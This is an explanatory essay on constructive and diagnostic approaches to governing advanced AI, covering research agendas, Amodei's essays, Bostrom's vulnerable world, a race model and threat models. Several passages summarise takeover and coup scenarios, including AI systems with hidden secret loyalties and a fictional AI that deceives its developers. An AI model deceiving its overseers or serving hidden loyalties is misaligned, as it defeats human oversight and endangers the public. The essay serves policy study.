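# Constructive and diagnostic approaches to AI governance and the long-term future

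## What the two approaches are

AI governance is the study and shaping of the norms, laws, policies and institutions that affect how people build and use AI. Part of the field concerns systems much more capable than today's, whose effects could last for centuries or permanently. People who work on that part disagree about what governance work should mainly do. Those who take the constructive approach start from a desirable future and design institutions and technical arrangements that would create or sustain it. Those who take the diagnostic approach start from possible catastrophes and dilemmas, and analyse what could cause them, how likely they are and what people would have to give up to prevent them.

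"Constructive" and "diagnostic" are labels for two tendencies rather than two schools of thought. Many authors do both kinds of work, sometimes in the same essay.

Four terms recur on both sides. *Advanced AI* has no fixed threshold. *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda from the University of Oxford, used the term for systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. The models of 2026 already meet that definition, and writers now usually mean systems that outperform human experts at nearly all intellectual work. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended would count even if most people survived. It would also be an example of *lock-in*, which occurs when values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively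 permanent. *Longtermism* is the view in moral philosophy that improving the long-run future is among the chief priorities of the present, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. It explains why so much of this literature focuses on permanent outcomes, though people who reject longtermism can also object to extinction.

### Goal, activity and mood

The terms "constructive" and "diagnostic" can suggest three separate contrasts. The first is in the goal, which may be to avoid a bad future or to reach a good one. The second is in the activity, which may be analysis (working out how things could happen and why) or design (drawing up an arrangement that somebody could put into practice). The third is in mood, meaning how likely an author thinks a good outcome is. It is easy to merge the three by taking "constructive" to mean hopeful and "diagnostic" to mean gloomy, and then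 to assume that hopeful people design while gloomy people analyse.

A treaty to prevent an AI catastrophe shows why the difference between goal and activity matters. Its goal is negative, but drafting it means designing inspection rights, thresholds and voting rules. Goal and activity can therefore vary separately, and recent publications include an example of each combination.

The most familiar kind of analysis has a negative goal, and people can do it without a picture of a good future. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and Kryś, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, examines how to estimate the risks that advanced AI poses to society. Regulatory proposals increasingly require such estimates, but there are still no rigorous quantitative methods for producing them. The paper compares two leading candidate methods. In one, analysts write scenarios and estimate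 the risk in each. In the other, they use a Bayesian network, a diagram of events linked by conditional probabilities, to help set risk thresholds.

The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its forecasts, has designed a plan for avoiding a bad outcome. *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled "Plan A", is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at all important tasks, from 2030 until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the world is on track for a "really scary status quo". *Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence blog post from the week of the release, describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal. A discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum introduced it as a "positive vision". Both descriptions are partly right, because the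 deal exists to prevent a disaster but the scenario also includes a "Citizen's Dividend" that shares the gains of a fast-growing economy with ordinary people.

Analysis can also look for weaknesses in people's hopes. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026) sorts the good futures that people have proposed for the time after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans in all areas) into five rough clusters, and lists what would have to be true for each to work. One cluster, liberal pluralism, would let groups pursue their own ideas of a good life and protect everyone's right to leave. The post points out that this requires an authority strong enough to enforce the right to leave against anybody, and that nobody can leave that authority.

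Finally, governance can be designed around a positive goal. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025) proposes that AI governance express a "proactive vision" for technology, aimed at human flourishing, rather than reactively defend the status quo. It holds that flourishing requires political stability and economic empowerment, and it bases its plan on "power-sharing liberalism", a philosophy that restores positive liberties to the liberal tradition.

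| | Analysis | Design |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoid a bad future** | Methods for estimating the risks of advanced AI (Jackson and colleagues) | A US–China deal to delay superintelligence (AI Futures Project) |
| **Reach a good future** | The assumptions behind each positive vision (*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*) | A governance plan for human flourishing (*A Roadmap for Governing AI*) |

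In their pure forms, the diagnostic approach occupies the top left of this grid and the constructive approach the bottom right. The other two cells belong fully to neither, and overlooking them causes a good deal of confusion. Doubt that people can plan institutions for a technology they have not yet seen is an objection to the whole right-hand column, including treaties against catastrophe. Doubt that people will ever agree on what is good applies instead to the bottom row, to analysis as well as design. Neither objection alone makes the case for the diagnostic approach as a whole.

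The rows also overlap, because the definition of existential catastrophe refers to the value the future could have had. Anyone who applies it to anything other than extinction therefore needs at least a rough idea of what makes a future valuable.

How optimistic people are varies independently of both. Dafoe's agenda concentrates on extreme risks, but its preface cautions that this need not mean they are probable. Conversely, the philosopher William MacAskill argues for aiming at much more than survival, yet takes a rather bleak view of the odds. He thinks the best possible future is probably a very narrow target, as Brobin (2026) recounts in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*. Optimism also need not lead to design. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how visions of the future shape AI policy, compares people worried about existential risk with accelerationists, who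 want AI development to go faster. Accelerationists are as hopeful as anyone in the debate, and many of them oppose new regulation. Critical AI scholars, the study's third group, write mostly about present harms and inequalities of power, and they fit neither approach well.

### How the field has divided its work

The split between the approaches appears in the agendas researchers have written for their field. Dafoe's agenda divides AI governance into three clusters, which he compares to parts of a project to build a new city. The first, the technical landscape, covers what AI systems could become able to do, how to measure and forecast progress, and how hard it will be to make the systems safe. It corresponds to the price and strength of steel. The second, AI politics, covers domestic politics, the international economy and military rivalry. It corresponds to the developers, residents and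 businesses with a stake in the city, whose motives conflict and who may harm one another. The third, AI ideal governance, corresponds to the master plan. It covers what people would build if they could cooperate well enough, and the agenda divides it into values, institutions and "positive visions".

Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed of the three, both in the agenda and among the people then working on AI governance. The agenda has nineteen pages on the technical landscape, fourteen on politics and four on ideal governance. Positive visions get one paragraph, with a footnote that reads only "Paretotopia?" (a future in which everybody gains). The imbalance was partly deliberate. Dafoe explains in the preface that risks are often more urgent to anticipate than opportunities, that markets are less likely to deal with risks, and that many people mind losses more than they value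 gains.

The clusters do not line up neatly with the grid, however. Some of the agenda's most concrete institutional ideas stand under politics, in a passage on how states might avoid or end an AI race. Dafoe sketches four models for an international body there, in order of strength:

- an agency that only sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what compliance means;
- a body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would also verify compliance and authorise sanctions against violators;
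- an institution with the means to enforce cooperation itself;
- an authority that would develop the technology on its own account and hold a monopoly on it, on the model of the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed for nuclear materials in 1946.

All of these designs aim to prevent something. In the pages on ideal governance, the goal is institutions that can both protect people from unsafe AI and serve their common values. Dafoe found in 2018 that thinking about what to aim for was especially scarce. Ideas for preventing a race were already circulating, many of them from the history of nuclear arms control.

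Five years later, Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* (2023) divided the field by activity alone. Problem-clarifying research tries to establish the facts that determine how hard advanced AI will be to govern: when it will arrive, what could go wrong with it, who is likely to build it, and which laws already apply. Option-identifying research lists the actors who could make a difference, such as AI companies, chip suppliers and states, along with the levers each one holds and how others might influence the use of those levers. Prescriptive research sets priorities and makes concrete proposals, such as licensing schemes, pauses in AI development and new international institutions.

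Maas saw more organised literature on the character of the problem than on concrete proposals. He made the remark in a list of the review's limitations and gave no count, and he estimated that the review captured at best about 70 per cent of the relevant work, much of which was unpublished. His impression is still useful because he had read very widely. But the gap he described differs from Dafoe's. A proposal to pause AI development is prescriptive in Maas's scheme and has a negative goal, so there could be many more proposals without anyone working out what a good future with AI would look like.

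Something close to that has happened since. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents a tool for systematically comparing hundreds of AI policies, which would have had little use when there were few proposals. Tech Policy Press reported in *The world must decide how to govern AI* that the chief executives of the three leading American AI companies all published plans for governing the technology within five weeks in June and July 2026. The AI Futures Project also moved from forecasting in *AI 2027*, its previous scenario, to planning in Plan A, which it presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction." Much of this new design work, including Plan A, aims to prevent harm.

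Work on positive goals has grown more slowly, according to people who do it. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that the vision of how humans might live well alongside trillions of AI systems was "just a void", and that he had no clue what such a society would look like. After a workshop held the same year, one of its organisers thought there was still "basically no plan or positive vision out there", according to *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*. MacAskill has since listed projects in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* to show that there is plenty to do, including ways to keep society's options open by preventing an autocracy after AGI. He leaves open which projects are tractable.

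Technical researchers have also taken up the contrast. *Positive Alignment* (2026) divides alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, into a negative kind that prevents harm and a positive kind that treats human flourishing as a technical target. It proposes the positive kind as a complement to the negative, and suggests changes to training data, training objectives and evaluation that might support it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* still describes the question of what to aim for as comparatively neglected. Researchers have some incentive to call their own question neglected, and none of the researchers cited here measured the literature, but they agree with one another and with what Dafoe wrote eight years earlier. The evidence is consistent with research on design having grown a lot and research on good futures having grown only somewhat.

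### Both approaches in one author's essays

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is one of the people Dafoe thanks in his agenda for their help. Amodei has since written at length using both approaches.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) sketches what a world with powerful AI might look like if everything goes right. Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He assumes it will arrive reasonably soon and asks what could happen over the following five to ten years in health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. For each area, he asks how much additional intelligence would help and what would limit its effect, such as slow experiments, missing data or the need to respect laws and human choices.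 In the grid's terms, most of the essay is analysis with a positive goal.

The constructive part of Amodei's essay is its discussion of governance, which is also the part he is least sure of. He expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but sees no strong reason to expect the same for democracy or peace. So he proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies secures a lead in powerful AI, then offers a share of the benefits to countries that support it. He also suggests that AI could help courts judge more impartially and help citizens claim public services they are entitled to. He calls these ideas somewhat vague and trusts them much less than his predictions about biology.

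Amodei also explains why he and his company usually talk about risks. He argues that market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, while deliberate action can change the risks a great deal. He adds that a company head who praises AI sounds like a propagandist, that he dislikes hearing people in his position talk like prophets, and that descriptions of radical futures tend to sound like science fiction. None of these reasons depends on believing that humanity's chances are poor.

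Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, discusses the dangerous period that the first essay assumed away. He imagines a country of 50 million geniuses appearing around 2027 and lists five things a national security adviser should worry about: the country may have hostile aims of its own; terrorists may use its inhabitants to cause destruction; a dictator or a company may use them to seize power; the country may wreck the labour market simply by competing in it; and the speed of change may destabilise societies in ways nobody foresees. Amodei then explains how measures against one danger can worsen another. Building AI carefully takes time, which autocracies could use to pull ahead. Tools that help democracies hold off autocracies could also help a tyrant at home. An overreaction to the threat of engineered pandemics could lead to a surveillance state.

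This closely matches the diagnostic approach, and its author thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. He describes the essay as an attempt to map the risks and begin a "battle plan" against them. His discussion of job losses, for example, includes better data, philanthropy and progressive taxation as responses. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in his *Fortune* article on the essay, recommended it more for the remedies than for the warnings.

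By June 2026 Amodei had moved on to legislation. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could hasten the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The essay also recommends wage insurance for people who have to take worse-paid jobs, long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, and new safeguards for civil liberties. Amodei explains that he had not asked for binding rules of this kind earlier because the form the risks would take was still unclear, and laws written before the risks had been diagnosed might have missed the dangers that mattered.

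Plan A appeared the following month. It too is a design for avoiding a bad outcome, but it contradicts Amodei on a central point. In January he had called it untenable to stop or even substantially slow the technology, because authoritarian states would continue anyway and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a promise to stop. He preferred to deny those states advanced chips so that democracies could use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to make each other such a promise, and relies on verification to enforce it.

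## Analysing catastrophic risks first

The disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project depends largely on the factual question of whether verification would work. Disputes like this are a natural starting point for the diagnostic approach. If researchers first worked out how a catastrophe could happen and which measures would make it less likely, people would have less reason to gamble on competing plans.

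The case for analysing catastrophic risks first rests on four premises: some failures are permanent, markets will not prevent them, a remedy chosen before anyone understands the cause can do harm, and people who survive can choose their own goals later. The first two are reasons to work on catastrophes, but they are equally good reasons to draft a treaty. Only the danger of a mistaken remedy is a reason to analyse the risks before designing a response, and only the survivors' ability to choose their own goals explains why work on a good future can wait.

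### Failures that nobody can reverse

Societies have usually learned to govern technologies by making mistakes and correcting them. Governments wrote many aviation rules after crashes and many drug laws after poisonings. This method requires survivors who can correct the mistake, and an existential catastrophe would leave none. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

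Permanence also supports the first of Dafoe's three reasons for concentrating on risks, which is that people often need to anticipate them sooner than opportunities. A medicine that arrives ten years late is too late for the people who died waiting but still helps everyone after them, whereas a safeguard that arrives after extinction helps nobody. People also cannot count on acting quickly once a danger is obvious. Bostrom points out that governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate its terms and set up institutions, and that a single reluctant country can delay the others for decades. During the Cold War all sides accepted that nuclear weapons might annihilate them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

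But opportunities can also expire. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, gives the example of agreements to share power after AGI. Such agreements may be possible only before AGI arrives, presumably because the winner of a race has little reason to sign one afterwards. A defender of Dafoe can reply that this opportunity is urgent only because the alternative is a permanent monopoly on power, which would itself be a catastrophe. The reply is less convincing for another of the paper's examples, the rules on who may claim resources in space. A poor early decision there could waste much of the future's potential without looking like a disaster to anyone alive at the time.

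### Harms that markets leave alone

Dafoe's second reason is that markets are often less likely to deal with risks. A company can sell a cure for cancer, but it cannot bill everyone who would have died in a war that it helped to prevent. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and Dafoe describes four catastrophic risks from AI in these terms:

- Rulers could use AI for lie detection, manipulation and surveillance, and so make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow.
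- AI could tempt a great power to start a preventive war, or speed up a crisis until people can no longer manage it.
- Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values.
- Competition could wear away what people care about, as each actor repeatedly gives up some of its values to keep pace with the others.

In each case the harm would cross borders and generations, and it would reach people who had never dealt with those responsible.

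Companies have some commercial reason to be careful, since customers avoid products that fail. But a company can lose no more than it owns, however much damage it does. A more difficult objection is that markets also neglect good things, such as basic research and fair access to its results. Market failure is therefore an argument for public action in general, including action to pursue a good future. It favours work on catastrophes only when combined with the claim that catastrophes are permanent.

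### Remedies that come too early

The history of the atomic bomb shows how a remedy for one danger can create another. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish dangerous results, and later joined Albert Einstein in warning President Roosevelt. As Bostrom recounts, the American government eventually responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. Many of the scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would build one first, yet they carried on after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb four years after the war, and the world's nuclear arsenals grew to 70,000 warheads. Building the bomb may still have been a reasonable response to the danger of a German one, given what people knew, but it did nothing to prevent an arms race.

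Measures against AI risks can backfire in less obvious ways. For instance, telling competing developers how far their rivals have got makes a race more dangerous under some conditions, even though it sounds like harmless transparency. People who act before they understand the mechanism could choose such a measure in good faith.

Analysis takes time, though, and the danger may arrive before it is finished. Amodei did not ask for binding rules until he thought the form of the risks had become clear. A government that waits for a complete diagnosis may never act. A sensible version of the diagnostic approach would require stronger evidence for some remedies than for others. A duty to report accidents needs little justification because it is easy to repeal, while a world authority that can enforce its decisions on every country needs a great deal.

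### Leaving goals to the survivors

If humanity survives with its options open, later generations can decide what the best future would look like, and they will probably know more, so nobody has to decide today. Leaving the decision to them fits Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. It also fits the common hope that countries with different ideas of a good life can still cooperate against shared dangers.

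*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* challenges one version of this premise, the "all or nothing" view that either people fail to align AI and permanently lose power, or they succeed and use it to solve their other problems. The paper argues that some of those problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that people will have very little time to deal with them. In its example, the twentieth century runs ten times faster, so the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

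Someone who wants to keep the premise can widen it, so that the task is to prevent anything that stops survivors from choosing freely and carefully, including dictatorship and hasty permanent decisions. This is a reasonable amendment, but researchers would then have to know which conditions allow people to choose well, which is a question about a good state of affairs as much as a bad one.

### Jonas and the heuristics of fear

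Dafoe's third reason for concentrating on risks is that people are loss averse, so preventing losses can greatly improve their welfare. The usual objection is that loss aversion depends on how someone describes a choice. Someone who had expected a cure for ageing would see a world without one as a loss, while someone else would see it as a missed gain. Dafoe's argument can still hold, because people's distress counts whether or not it is rational. But it applies mainly to people who already have something to lose, and much less to those who might live centuries from now, whose interests are the main concern of longtermist arguments.

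The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) gave fear a larger role. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English translation 1984) is mainly about biotechnology and the slow damage technology does to the environment. According to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014), scholars generally credit the book with the theoretical foundations of the precautionary principle. Jonas thought fear could be a heuristic, an aid to discovering what we value. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he wrote. For example, people recoil when they imagine biotechnology distorting human nature, and their reaction shows them something about human nature that they want to keep.

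This kind of fear takes effort, and Jonas contrasted it with the fear of violent death, which Thomas Hobbes put at the centre of politics and which arises without practice. People do not fear the troubles of distant generations in the same way, because they will not share them. Jonas therefore proposed that people have two duties: to imagine the long-term effects of technology, and to let themselves be moved by what they imagine.

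Jonas also argued that because the stakes are so large and people can predict so little, they should give forecasts of doom priority over forecasts of bliss. He based this rule on the axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. An imagined disaster only has to be possible, not likely, to reveal a principle of this kind. That makes the method attractive when nobody has a rigorous way to calculate the odds, as Jackson and colleagues found for advanced AI.

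The rule gives no clear answer, however, when both action and inaction could end in disaster. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and that ruling it out would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to stop and wait, but they would also have had reason to continue, because they feared that Hitler would not wait. Jonas's axiom does not easily rank these two dangers, since it protects humanity's essence as well as its existence.

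Jonas did not expect fear to settle such cases alone. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) quotes his remark that fear is "surely not the last word" in the search for goodness but an extremely useful first one. On this reading, fear identifies what deserves protection, and people still have to weigh one danger against another. This defence is fair to Jonas, but it makes his rule less decisive than it first appears.

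Critics have also accused Jonas of favouring an environmental dictatorship. He wrote about the possible need for a well-meaning tyranny, and even for a "noble lie", to make people live within nature's limits. Dinneen replies that these passages themselves use fear to persuade people to change willingly before someone forces them to. Franzini Tibaldeo likewise thinks that Jonas raised the prospect of tyranny as something to avoid. Both may be right about his intentions, but the critics still have a point about the method, because a disaster frightening enough to justify any sacrifice could also justify tyranny.

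Jonas also saw a limit to diagnosis. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued that calling something an emergency usually implies some idea of what would not be one, just as sickness implies an idea of health. If so, even someone fully committed to the diagnostic approach needs a rough idea of a world in good order.

### A race that nobody wants to end in disaster

It would be natural to think that developers will take enough care if a disaster would hurt them as much as everyone else. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to show why they might not. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The model has five parts:

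- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill at building AI. The model draws it at random for each team, between 0 and a maximum called μ.
- **Safety (s)** is the level of precaution that a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- **The score** is c − s, because precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- **The outcome** depends only on the winner. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
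- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. When e is 0 a team does not care who wins. When e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the stronger team the leader, the weaker one the follower, and the gap between their capabilities D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − D. The follower therefore compares two expected values:

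- Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e.
- Overtaking is worth about s − D, because the follower succeeds with that probability and values its own success at 1.

The follower stays behind as long as s − D is no greater than s(1 − e). Multiplying out the right-hand side gives s − D ≤ s − se, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without being overtaken, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result without the intermediate steps.

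Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, staying behind would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the follower, while overtaking would be worth almost 0.4. The follower would cut its precautions and win. Both teams would prefer a safer race, but neither can make it safer by acting alone. This situation is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

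Under the formula, if the lead stayed at 0.2 and enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the leader would take every precaution. If enmity were instead at its maximum of 1, the chance of disaster would rise to 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all the capabilities teams might have, and compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. The table shows the chances of disaster that their formulas give when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5.

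| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is never worse than knowledge in this model, which surprised its authors. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows a rival is close behind. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that danger increases the more teams know about one another, but the results are more mixed. As the table shows, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is fairly low and capability does not matter much, but private knowledge is safer when enmity is at its maximum.

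The number of teams also has a mixed effect. Extra teams increase the danger when every team's capability is public. They also increase it when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, unless capability matters so much that the race stays completely safe. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams increase the danger if capability matters little but can reduce it if capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

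The model helps explain why a shared fear of disaster is not enough to keep a race safe, and it identifies the conditions that matter: the size of the lead, the hostility between competitors, what they know about each other and how much speed they gain by cutting corners. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure enmity between real AI companies on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model leaves out governments, leaks, repeated rounds and teams with different attitudes.

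Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, and that funders could favour lines of research in which teams gain little by being reckless. But the suggestions can conflict. Secrecy about capabilities sometimes lowers the risk in the model, but in practice it makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. A treaty with inspections, such as Plan A, has to both give competitors information and restrain them.

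### The vulnerable world and the surveillance dilemma

A race is dangerous because a few powerful competitors have bad incentives. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis also covers dangers from people whom ordinary incentives do not influence. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require cooperation between states, and people have very varied motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of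 more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction and would not fear punishment. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

Bostrom then goes through the possible defences. Secrecy fails because other scientists would rediscover the method, and restricting materials fails when they are already in every home. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught. Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little. Even halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the technology could be so powerful that one willing person is enough. The remaining defence is to stop attackers while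 they are still preparing, which would require the authorities to watch everybody.

Bostrom describes a possible surveillance system in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would step in when it flagged suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of the world's GDP. Building it would take time, so governments might have to start before a specific danger appeared.

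But such a system could protect a tyrant from rebellion indefinitely. A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so a system meant to prevent one such catastrophe could cause another. Bostrom thinks some vulnerabilities would also require strong global governance, which raises a similar problem. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, people might have nowhere left to try an alternative.

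No single remedy works for every type of vulnerability. Surveillance addresses mass destruction by individuals. It does much less about a military technology that rewards whichever state strikes first, and it could make that problem worse, because strong control over their own populations has historically helped states fight bloodier wars. Ordinary penalties after the fact, if every state agreed to impose them, might be enough to deal with a much more severe version of global warming, in which billions of small actions add up to a disaster.

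Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether governments should build the surveillance system, and he says almost nothing about its disadvantages. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The paper therefore establishes only that people would face a choice between two terrible risks if destructive technology became cheap enough and no narrower defence worked. Bostrom suggests some narrower defences for biology, such as background checks in certain laboratories and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. Whether institutions could monitor more widely without enabling tyranny is a problem of design.

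### Threat models, scenarios and evidence reviews

Formal models and thought experiments deliberately leave out most of the world. Researchers who want to describe how an AI catastrophe could unfold use three other methods. A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could happen. A *scenario* describes one possible course of events in detail. An *evidence review* gathers what researchers already know and assesses how strong the evidence is.

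*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought (2025), is a threat model. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could remove this obstacle by replacing them. The report identifies three routes to a coup. A head of state or company executive could build an AI workforce openly loyal to one person. Someone could hide secret loyalties in AI systems that others then adopt. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI exceptionally good at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. The report concludes that the risk is serious even in established democracies. It also proposes many remedies, including rules that forbid AI systems to assist in coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful systems for several groups that can check one another.

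*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. The changes can reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need human workers may use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws may speed up the replacement of workers. The paper's suggestions include measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence and strengthening democratic control, but Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

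*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company as AI takes over its research, a Chinese rival steals one of its models, and its staff find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them. The story then splits into two endings. In the first, the company keeps racing because China is close behind, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the second, the company slows down and builds a more transparent system, which leaves a very small group with enormous power. The first ending resembles the race model with a small lead and high enmity. The AI Futures Project meant the scenario as a forecast and did not endorse many of the choices that save humanity in the second ending.

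A story this specific is almost certainly wrong in many details, as its authors knew. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveyed ways of thinking about the future of AI and found none that could reliably predict it. Experts tend to predict poorly because they have biases and partial views, and because trends change direction. Fiction has other problems, including the need to entertain. Avin nevertheless thinks these methods can widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language. He has the most hope for workshops and role-plays in which people with different expertise act out a scenario together, provided the exercise is realistic and draws on data. These exercises test whether a plan still makes sense when other people respond to it, which a single author can easily overlook.

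The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well current safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the report, which had more than 100 expert contributors and advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It found solid evidence for some harms, such as criminal uses of AI, and much more uncertainty about others, such as loss of control. Several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that new models would help novices make biological weapons. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

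The report's remit does not include recommending specific policies. It assesses technical safeguards and company practices, but leaves governments to decide what to require. This is useful because countries that disagree about regulation can still endorse the same account of the evidence.

*AI Going Rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. The papers often described AI as if it were a human rival, and a considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness or other mental states that are hard to observe. Few paid attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues argue that this speculation distracts regulators from present harms, and they want researchers to examine how AI is embedded in society before discussing the worst possible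 outcome.

Bareis and colleagues' findings are a good reason to distrust a threat model whose steps nobody can check, but they count for less against the newer work. Their search took place in September 2024, before any of the four publications above appeared, and covered only peer-reviewed journal articles in two large databases. *AI-Enabled Coups* and *Gradual Disempowerment* are largely about institutions, economic dependence and concentrated power, subjects the review found missing, and neither argument depends on machines being conscious. But both describe things that have not happened, so their plausibility depends on whether each step follows from the one before.

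### What officials can do with a diagnosis

A minister who accepts all of these analyses may still not know what to do next. Bostrom himself observes that risk assessment lowers a risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure. An alarming diagnosis can even make matters worse if officials respond with the first measure available.

People who do diagnostic work have a partial answer. A good diagnosis rules out some options and shows where others would take effect. Someone who understands the race model will not rely on developers' fear of disaster, and will ask whether a policy changes the lead, the hostility or the reward for cutting corners. Someone who has read *AI-Enabled Coups* will ask who can give instructions to a government's AI systems and who can inspect them. Officials can put these questions to a company or write them into a contract, even without a plan for the whole transition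 to advanced AI.

Analysing catastrophic risks first works best for narrow dangers. A coup has identifiable steps, and each step suggests a safeguard. But the loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes would come from millions of ordinary decisions to use a cheaper or better machine, and forbidding any one of them would achieve very little. *Gradual Disempowerment* can help governments decide what to measure, but stopping the process would require designing economic and political institutions that still serve people when they no longer depend on people's work.

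## Designing institutions for a desirable future

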